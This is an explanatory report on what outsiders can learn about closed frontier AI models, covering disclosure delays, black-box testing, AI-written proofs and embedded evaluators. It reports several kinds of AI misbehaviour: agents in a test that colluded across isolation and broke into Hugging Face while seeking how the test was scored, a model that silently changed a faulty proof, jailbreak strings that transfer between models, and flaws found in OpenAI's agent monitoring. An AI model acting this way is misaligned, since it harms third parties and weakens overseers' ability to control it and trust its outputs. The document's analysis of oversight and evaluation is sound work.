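OpenAI admitted that publishing would give its competitors a clearer picture of its position. Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage, and he proposed that all developers agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they can better understand and monitor their models. The company had charted similar measurements in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, but it released this longer series only after its scores, which had hardly moved for years, improved sharply. A company that wants rivals to accept a common limit also has more to gain from disclosure than one that only wants to inform researchers.

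A limit on pre-training perplexity would give companies a reason to manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give any word containing that letter a probability of zero, so its log-perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or find it hard to say whether a change in the training method counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a wider slowdown.

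Anthropic had not published comparable scores when Zvi wrote. He suggests that securities law may be the reason. The company had just sold shares to the public and had to be careful about what it disclosed during a "quiet period" that lasted until December 14. If it released an important figure so soon, investors could ask why the figure was missing from the documents for the share sale. OpenAI did not have this problem. A stock market listing can therefore delay what a company tells researchers, even though it is supposed to make the company tell investors more.

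### What inside information is worth

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who drafted the post with the claim about Chinchilla, tried to estimate how much AI company staff know that he does not. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier developer, with its access to private information, and a crystal ball that showed him everything he would later learn anyway. He guessed that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the ball showed him 2.5 months ahead.

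He got a similar answer from the company staff he asked, but he didn't conduct a proper survey. The figure also applies to someone unusually well connected, who constantly talks to company staff and occasionally hears what seem to be important secrets. It would presumably be larger for a university researcher without such contacts.

Shlegeris gives several reasons for such a low number. An employee learns only one company's secrets, and not all of them, because companies restrict some information to particular teams. Competition also pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months after pretraining, whereas Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after staff began using it, even though the company had no plans to release the model at the time. Insiders can also be as surprised as everyone else. ChatGPT's success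 surprised the people who built it, and employees of American companies did not expect DeepSeek's V3 model to be so good.

He also thinks companies have few technical secrets that matter for safety. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, and anyone can study them to learn about many aspects of training. He concedes that their methods may be further behind than their performance suggests, because their developers have probably relied on distillation from stronger models.

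The three cases all have lags that were, or could have been, much longer than 2.5 months:

| Finding | What insiders knew | What outsiders believed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to divide computing power | Reportedly, that size and data should grow together | Size should grow much faster than data | Unknown, at most 26 months |
| How to train a model to reason | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked | The secret was probably search and step-by-step grading | At least 10 months until o1, and 14 until a public recipe |
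| How pretraining was progressing | The score of each new model | Leaks suggested a plateau, and executives denied it | About two years after the public dispute began |

This does not refute the estimate, because a lag measures how long people wait for a fact, while Shlegeris is estimating how useful all the facts are together. Suppose an employee knows 20 things that outsiders don't. If 19 of them come out after a month and the last after two years, the average wait is just over two months, however useful that last one is. The crystal ball would also show Shlegeris new results from every company and university, including results that no insider has yet.

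But an average can hide the most important fact. In January 2024, an outsider who could see everything that would be published by mid-March still would not have known that o1 was coming or how it worked. For anyone trying to predict how AI would improve that year, the right job at OpenAI would have been far more useful than that preview. Shlegeris accepts that the Chinchilla rule and OpenAI's early work on reasoning were important secrets, but says there are probably fewer like them now.

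The cases also provide little evidence about the kind of information he values most. He ranks technical advances as the least important inside knowledge and early news of what models can do as somewhat more important. He would most like to know how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how they fix it. Very little is public, for example, about how frontier developers carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Some employees have told him that such information moderately changed their views about the danger of AI, while others did not think it made much difference. Nobody can measure the publication delay for most of this knowledge, because the companies still keep it private.

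Shlegeris expects the gap to narrow for a while and then perhaps widen dramatically. If one company's models greatly speed up its own research, it may get so far ahead that it can compete without releasing them. Rumours might also stop reaching outsiders. Two months would then bring much more progress than they do today, so an outsider who was two months behind could be working on problems that no longer mattered, and the public might hear of a decision only when it was too late to change it. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The unnamed insiders told Mills that staff were debating whether to keep frontier models internal. This is close to what Shlegeris fears, although the insiders gave safety as the reason.

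Shlegeris mentions some pressures on companies to disclose more, such as a California law that makes them report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Employees may also demand more openness, especially after a visible accident.

### Secrets that never came out

The typical delay between discovery and publication looks shorter than it is, because it can be measured only for findings that were eventually published. Suppose companies made ten important discoveries five years ago, published five of them after a year and are still hiding the rest. A historian would find five cases with an average delay of one year. The average for all ten is already at least three years, and it increases every month the others stay hidden.

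The opposite bias also exists, because people write about secrets that lasted a long time or caused a sensation, and hardly anyone records that a company held back a minor result for three weeks. The three cases here are famous, so their lags may be much longer than those of ordinary findings.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell that a published finding was once withheld. Without the remark by Buck and Anders, the Chinchilla rule would look like a discovery DeepMind made first and shared promptly. Competitors may have already known other published results without saying so. Historians could date GCHQ's discoveries because the agency eventually released its internal papers. AI companies presumably have similar records in their messages and experiment logs, but they have no obligation to keep them or let anyone read them.

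## What can be learned about a closed model from outside

Outsiders can experiment on a closed model without waiting for the company to publish what it knows, and surveys cited by Michaelov and colleagues show that researchers in many fields do. Most of these experiments use the model's answers as evidence about the model. Michaelov and colleagues think such evidence is usually unreliable because the model may change or become unavailable, its answers may depend on the product built around it, and the company withholds numbers needed for many tests.

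### Models that change or vanish

A finding about a model is of little use unless the model keeps behaving in much the same way. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had three versions of GPT-4o, and the one that users got by default could change with each release. Companies also retire old models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments on them. Even without a new release, a model can answer differently when it runs on different chips or after the company rounds its weights to save memory, and companies rarely disclose such details.

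In the best-known example, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. According to Michaelov and colleagues, performance on a test of whether a number is prime differed by up to 60% between the two versions. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the original test had used 500 numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4 had nearly always answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. On such a list, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, even though neither can tell primes from other numbers. Both would score 50% if half the numbers were prime. They found a similar flaw in the programming test, which failed the June version for adding formatting marks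 around its code and never checked whether the code was correct. They concluded that the model's behavior had changed, but that the study gave no evidence that it had become less capable.

Changing versions are still a problem despite their criticism, because software that relied on the March answers could still have broken in June. But the criticism shows that someone who sees only a model's answers can easily mistake a change in behavior for a loss of ability. Nobody can now rerun the GPT-3.5 half of the comparison, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model.

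A company could fix much of this by letting researchers choose an exact version of a model, keeping that version available for a reasonable period, and giving some assurance that it had done so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does this.

### The product around the model

A chatbot contains more than a language model, so outsiders often cannot tell which part of it produced an answer. If a closed system correctly multiplies two ten-digit numbers, the answer looks the same whether the language model did the arithmetic or the system called a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

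A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and other software then picks one. If the model gives "yes" a 60% chance and "no" 40%, software that always takes the most likely token answers "yes" every time, while software that draws at random according to those probabilities answers "no" 40% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know which method the company uses could describe the same model as either certain or undecided.

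Outsiders currently have no reliable way around this. If a company kept its versions stable, outsiders could still test the whole product and compare it with others, as a consumer magazine tests cars, but they could not say why one product did better than another.

### Missing probabilities

Many of the best tests of a language model use the probabilities it assigns to words. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the physical situation, a researcher can check whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The word the model rates most probable may be neither, so the researcher can't make this comparison from its text alone.

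Asking the model directly which word makes more sense instead tests whether it can answer questions about sentences. Larger and more heavily trained models tend to be better at that, so the substitute test can make closed models look better than they are. Similarly, when a doctor asks a chatbot how sure it is of a diagnosis, the percentage it writes may not match the probability it calculated.

Companies have a commercial reason to hide the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that these scores can reveal a model's design. In its last step, the model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 entries, at most 1,024 sets of scores can be independent of one another, however many an attacker collects. The attacker can therefore find the length of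 the list, a basic measure of the network's size, by collecting sets until new ones add no information. For less than $20, the team found that two of OpenAI's older models had lists of 1,024 and 2,048 entries. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their services returned, which protected their designs but also left researchers with less information.

### Which aims a closed model can serve

Michaelov and colleagues sort research by what it is trying to establish:

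| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce answers that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only with stable versions | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the product | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the company also supplies the missing information | Yes |
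| Explain behaviour from internal computations | No | Sometimes, but researchers may also need the training data or code |

They also accept closed models in studies of how AI products affect people, since those are the systems people use. Their standard is strict for the middle rows. A large difference between two products that appears month after month is surely worth reporting, even if nobody can attribute it to the models. But the standard explains why thousands of test scores can provide so little understanding. It also explains why mathematics looks like the area where secrecy should matter least, since people can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it.

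### 722 manuscripts from a model nobody can use

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations that describe moving fluids, by proving that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model, whose training had begun only on August 28, had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but it did not say which. It said that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and that staff were discussing how best to inform the field.

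OpenAI published the results on October 6. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model. It released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

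Nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, had formed an independent advisory body, AGMAI, after OpenAI approached some of them. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, AGMAI had already asked companies, as its first request, to stop testing advanced problems on models that the rest of the field cannot use. If they continued, they should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time and cost of each result, how they chose the problems, and how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve.

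OpenAI consulted the group and followed part of this advice. It gave the number of problems attempted, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that it gave no computing time for individual problems. No published account explains why OpenAI withheld the prompts. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly but has not given a date.

There were two kinds of objection. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the whole exercise. It wrote that nobody had asked for the work and that releasing over 700 files at once was "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). AGMAI's concern was closer to that of Michaelov and colleagues. According to the Indian Express, AGMAI warned that private models could create a two-tier system in which companies get ahead of everyone else in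 the subject.

Publication exposed mistakes quickly. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If OpenAI had kept the manuscripts private, fewer people could have checked them for errors.

### A computer-checked proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If Lean accepts a proof and the theorem is stated correctly, the theorem is almost certainly true. It seems natural to conclude that the paper with the same title is right too.

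*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean can accept a model's translation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, to translate a faulty proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have believed the faulty version.

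The team then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two did not match. One step in the paper limits how sharply a function can vary by controlling four more derivatives (repeated rates of change) of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five more, so the paper claims something stronger than the code proves. Another step, on the effect of pressure, has a different formula and a different argument in the code.

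Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem is probably correct, but anyone who reads the paper to learn how the solution works is studying a different argument from the one the computer checked. A simple partial remedy would be for companies to publish a file linking each step of a paper to the matching code, as AGMAI had already suggested.

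### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI withheld more in physics. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. It makes very accurate predictions, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent theory. On October 26 OpenAI announced that a model had done so. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists reviewed it.

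Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* explains that OpenAI took a different approach to releasing its results in each field. It published its new mathematics outright. For a result in computer science, it released the model's output and asked outside experts to write explanations. For Yang–Mills, it left the release to the physicists. OpenAI said it would not seek academic credit for any of these discoveries.

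*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on the blog of Columbia University mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quotes OpenAI's announcement, which dates the written proof to September 9. The company said it waited to release such a long and complex work until the Lean version was complete, on October 16. Waiting for the Lean version explains the first five weeks, but not the delay after October 16.

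On November 10 the physicists said they were satisfied that the Lean code proved the right theorem, and published about a million lines of it. They withheld the written proof, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On November 25 they released everything they had, so outsiders could read the proof 11 weeks after the model wrote it.

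Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) gave the committee's reasons in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, they wrote, but a person has to judge whether it proves the theorem the company announced. OpenAI's first formal statement had been slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stricter tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. They thought these problems justified a short, fixed delay, but decided that physicists in general should discuss and set the rules, and that the committee would not withhold anything before that discussion.

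In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit argued that a month of secrecy had helped OpenAI's publicity and stopped knowledgeable people from challenging its claims. A commenter added that the committee had not kept a misleading claim from spreading, because OpenAI had already publicized it. This point about timing is fair, since reviewers could have caught the weak theorem and the missing credit just as well before the announcement. People would then not have had to argue about a proof they could not read.

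The meaning of the result is also in dispute. Woit wrote in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that, under the official description of the Millennium Prize problem, the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved is not enough unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. Yet Arthur Jaffe, who wrote that description with Witten, is on the committee that approved the proof, and Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". In these accounts, neither says that the proof meets the condition Woit quotes.

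Openness alone would not have settled the matter either. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman have posted much of their AI-assisted work on Yang–Mills, but Woit complains that their proof of the four-dimensional case runs to tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

### What the proofs establish about the model

A correct proof of a result that had eluded mathematicians for decades shows that OpenAI has a system that can produce such a proof. In Michaelov and colleagues' terms, this evidence is an existence proof, and secrecy about the system does not weaken it.

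The success rate is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) points to the need for a "denominator", the number of problems that a model tried. When OpenAI published ten earlier proofs in the summer, it said each had cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) observed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same money on and failed to solve. The October release allows an estimate. If each of the 372 groups answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. The true figure would be higher if OpenAI left out correct results it considered minor, and lower if more of the proofs turn out to be wrong. A mathematician still couldn't use it to predict how the model would do on a new problem, because the rate will be much higher on problems that experts think are nearly solved than on problems picked at random.

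Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the work to attribute to the model. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work with some independence) 88 hours, according to The Next Web. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. By contrast, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that a single agent had produced nearly every October manuscript from a single prompt, Engadget reports. A prompt might state only the problem or also suggest a strategy, and the model's achievement would be very different in each case. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results.

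The originality of the proofs is just as hard to judge. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that ten Balabans might have finished the work by the 1990s. This suggests that much of the model's contribution was sustained work on an enormous known programme, though someone who could search its training data might find more or less of the argument there than expected. Witten knows of no comparable foundation for the unsolved half of the problem, so solving that half would be better evidence of the model's capacity for new ideas.

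The proofs also don't show whether the model admits when it is stuck, or how reliable it is where nobody can check its answers.

### Research that needs a fully open model

Researchers who want to know how a model came to behave as it does can study a fully open model instead of a closed one. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, released Olmo 3 in this way, and its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists work that outsiders have done with the model. Because Ai2 compiled the list itself, it may favor successes.

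One of the studies concerns test questions that end up in the training data. Developers try to remove them, often by looking for matching strings of words, but this can miss paraphrases. Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make progress look greater than it is. No one outside a frontier developer could run this study on a closed model.

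A team from the University of Texas, Northeastern University and a cancer hospital studied how Olmo 3 reasons about drug names. They could search its training text and compare it with the model's answers. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins checked whether the knowledge cutoff dates in Olmo models' answers match the information the models rely on. A researcher studying a closed model may notice that such a date seems wrong but has no record of the training text to check it against.

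Fully open models also allow experiments on training. In 2023 Stella Biderman and colleagues took a partly trained model from their Pythia series, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining data, and continued the training. The finished model showed less gender bias on standard tests than the original. Because the rest of the training was identical, they could attribute the difference to the pronouns. Even close observation of a finished model gives much weaker evidence of what caused its behaviour.

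Releasing a model's weights without its training data allows fewer kinds of research than releasing both. Anyone can examine DeepSeek-R1's weights, for example, but nobody outside the company can trace one of its answers back to the text it learned from.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That is a short wait for someone who wants to study what today's AI can do. The gap is also shorter than the disclosure lag for reasoning models and the upper bound on the lag for the Chinchilla rule, partly because rivals can match a model's performance without learning how its maker achieved it.

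The figure compares released models, and a closed model may have spent months inside the company before its release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release and an open-weight rival catches up four months after release, researchers who need weights start seven months behind the developer's staff, who may by then be studying a successor.

Two models with equal scores also aren't necessarily alike, since distillation can give an open model similar abilities through different training. Fully open models are even further behind. The largest version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020, although Ai2 trained it on far more text. So the models that outsiders can understand best are among the least similar to the ones people worry about.

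### When a finding carries over

Researchers can find some weaknesses in closed models without access to their weights, by studying open models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of apparently meaningless characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. They then tried the same strings on closed models. The attack's highest success rates were about 88% on GPT-3.5 and about 54% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2.

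The open models had learned partly from conversations with ChatGPT, which the researchers suggested as one reason the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models. A finding is more likely to carry over from an open model to a closed one when both share whatever caused it, such as the basic design of the network, the goal of predicting text, or a common source of data. If a behaviour comes from the way a company scores answers during reinforcement learning, an open model trained with different scores may not show it.

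Researchers can make better guesses about a closed model by looking for the same result in several unrelated open models of different sizes. If a pattern appears in all of them and grows steadily with size, it is reasonable to guess that a larger closed model has it too. A pattern found in only one small model could be a quirk of that model. Even a steady pattern may not hold if the closed model has abilities that no open model has yet acquired.

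Outside researchers can also use the finding to predict what the closed model will write, as Zou and colleagues did. A failed prediction is strong evidence that the explanation does not apply, at least to the product as sold. A successful prediction is weaker evidence that it does apply, because different internal processes can lead to the same text. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes paper of autumn 2026 and its Lean code reached the same theorem by different arguments, and nobody could have told from the theorem that the arguments differed.

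The product around the model can also distort the test's result. If a company has added a filter that blocks the strange strings, the attack will fail even though the model remains vulnerable. An outsider who sees a refusal may not know which part of the system caused it, which is another case of the credit assignment problem.

### Insiders who study their own models

Only a company's staff, or people it gives access, can look directly at what happens inside a closed model. For example, in October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a detailed study of the internal computations by which Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text.

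The task is harder than it looks because the model receives text as tokens, which vary in length, and is not given the number of characters a line holds. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total as a position along a curve in the space of its internal numbers. It represents the width of the line in a similar way. Some of its components then rotate one curve against the other to determine how much room is left. The model compares that room with the length of the next word and starts a new line if the word will not fit.

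The team tested this explanation by changing the internal numbers, and the model's predictions changed as expected. They also used it to find visual illusions. Certain pairs of characters, such as "@@", drew the attention of the counting components to the wrong place, so the model misjudged the line's length.

Outsiders could not repeat the central part of this study because they did not have the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could not look inside the model for cases where the explanation fails, or test a rival explanation on the same internal numbers, so they had to trust the researchers' choice of examples. By contrast, readers of Coppersmith's account of DES had the full cipher and could check his rules against it.

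The paper still gives outsiders a specific idea of what to look for, which they could not have learned by questioning the model. Someone who had seen only Claude's output would have noticed that it breaks lines in the right places but would have had little reason to suspect a curve. Outsiders can now test the idea on an open-weight model with the same kind of tools, and they can try the illusions on any model that accepts text.

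Publication helps Anthropic as well, since its researchers cannot look for the curve in rivals' closed models. If a university team found the same curve in several open models, that would be good evidence that language models tend to develop it. If the team found something else, Anthropic would learn that its explanation does not extend to those models.

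## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can read records that a company would never publish and tell the field what they contain. If readers trust the evaluator, they can learn something about a closed model without the company showing its rivals how to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. By then two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, had already worked inside OpenAI. METR tests what AI models can do and how they might cause harm.

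METR had previously studied OpenAI's models from outside, with some special access. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it query two versions of the model and read the unedited chain of thought. METR (2026) begins its post on the results by stating that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

### Six days at OpenAI

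In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the company let them see and what they found.

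The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

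OpenAI had chosen the 1,196 transcripts in that set by a simpler rule, searching for agents that had communicated on a particular message board. The investigators could now check how complete their evidence was by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If they had left after two days, they would have relied on a much smaller sample that the company had selected.

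They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. No outsider could have learned this by querying OpenAI's products, because about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that the company did not intend to release.

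The investigators could not query that model either, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't. They had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, several of whom they found forthcoming and helpful.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 worth of free computing credit and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. They also made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that their own assistants had misled them. The case gives some support to both explanations for the field's poor understanding, because outsiders would not have known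 how the agents organised themselves without access, and three experts who had access still struggled to make sense of it.

They also had little chance to find out why it had happened. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they did what other agents asked, but investigating this was out of scope.

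METR had wanted such investigations to go further. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that METR proposed finding out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower review could give the public basic facts sooner.

The question about a wider pattern has since become more pressing. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, the investigators examined a very small part of what OpenAI knew about its agents' misbehaviour.

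### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. In one noted redaction, OpenAI withheld details of how it trained and used the internal model, citing intellectual property.

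OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can see where text was redacted, but not which findings came first in an earlier draft or how strongly they were worded. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But Reuters reports that they also acknowledged that a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their drafting, editing and redactions.

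The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. This pressure came from the company's power to decide who sees its records. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

A second review, which overlapped with the first, gave outsiders deeper access, but the public learned less from it. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI had someone accompany them and kept its devices in the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page report for the company.

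The public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the two groups could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review clearly helped OpenAI, but it did much less for researchers elsewhere who want to know how well such monitoring works, or for another company whose system might have the same flaws.

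An evaluator's right to announce redactions affects how much readers can trust a report that mentions none. Suppose that one in five reports has something important redacted. If evaluators always say so, readers can trust that a report without a warning is complete. If a contract forbids them to say so, readers have to assume a 20% chance that something important is missing. If evaluators are free to speak but keep quiet half the time for fear of losing access, the chance for a report without a warning is still 11%. A contract that lets evaluators disclose redactions therefore solves only part of the problem that the Hugging Face investigators described.

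### The dispute over editorial control

Both companies had made generous promises to outside evaluators in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted them to be free to report their main results "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for the evaluators, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems.

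In October, Reuters reported that the two companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they had learned to a rival. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

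Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told its previous evaluators that they controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while they established a working relationship. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

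OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer review of its monitoring system had followed a different arrangement.

Anthropic concedes a good deal in its answer, because a right to approve a new evaluator's report is editorial control. A company may reasonably be cautious with people it does not know, but an evaluator that has to earn its independence from the company it is judging has a reason to make its first report easy to accept. In September Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled the terms for access and reporting.

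Researchers set out their minimum conditions in a public letter that more than 200 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The request for protection responds to the fear that the Hugging Face investigators admitted to, but such protection is hard to enforce because a company can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason.

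### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ in subject and in what the public can learn from them:

| Evaluator | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI must confirm what employees say in conversation, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
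| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's agreement is one of the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They plan two public reports. Under the terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told them, they can say so and explain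 how this limits their conclusions.

Transluce's staff were due to start six weeks of work at OpenAI in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce has editorial control and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but an unredacted copy will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

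These terms are better for readers than those of the summer monitoring review, because both groups can say when secrecy has affected their work. But the rule on internal models covers the subject outsiders know least about. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, the board committee can learn this in December or January, but the field may have to wait until OpenAI releases the model, which it might never do.

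Critics mostly objected that the evaluators had too little access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks open interviews are important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

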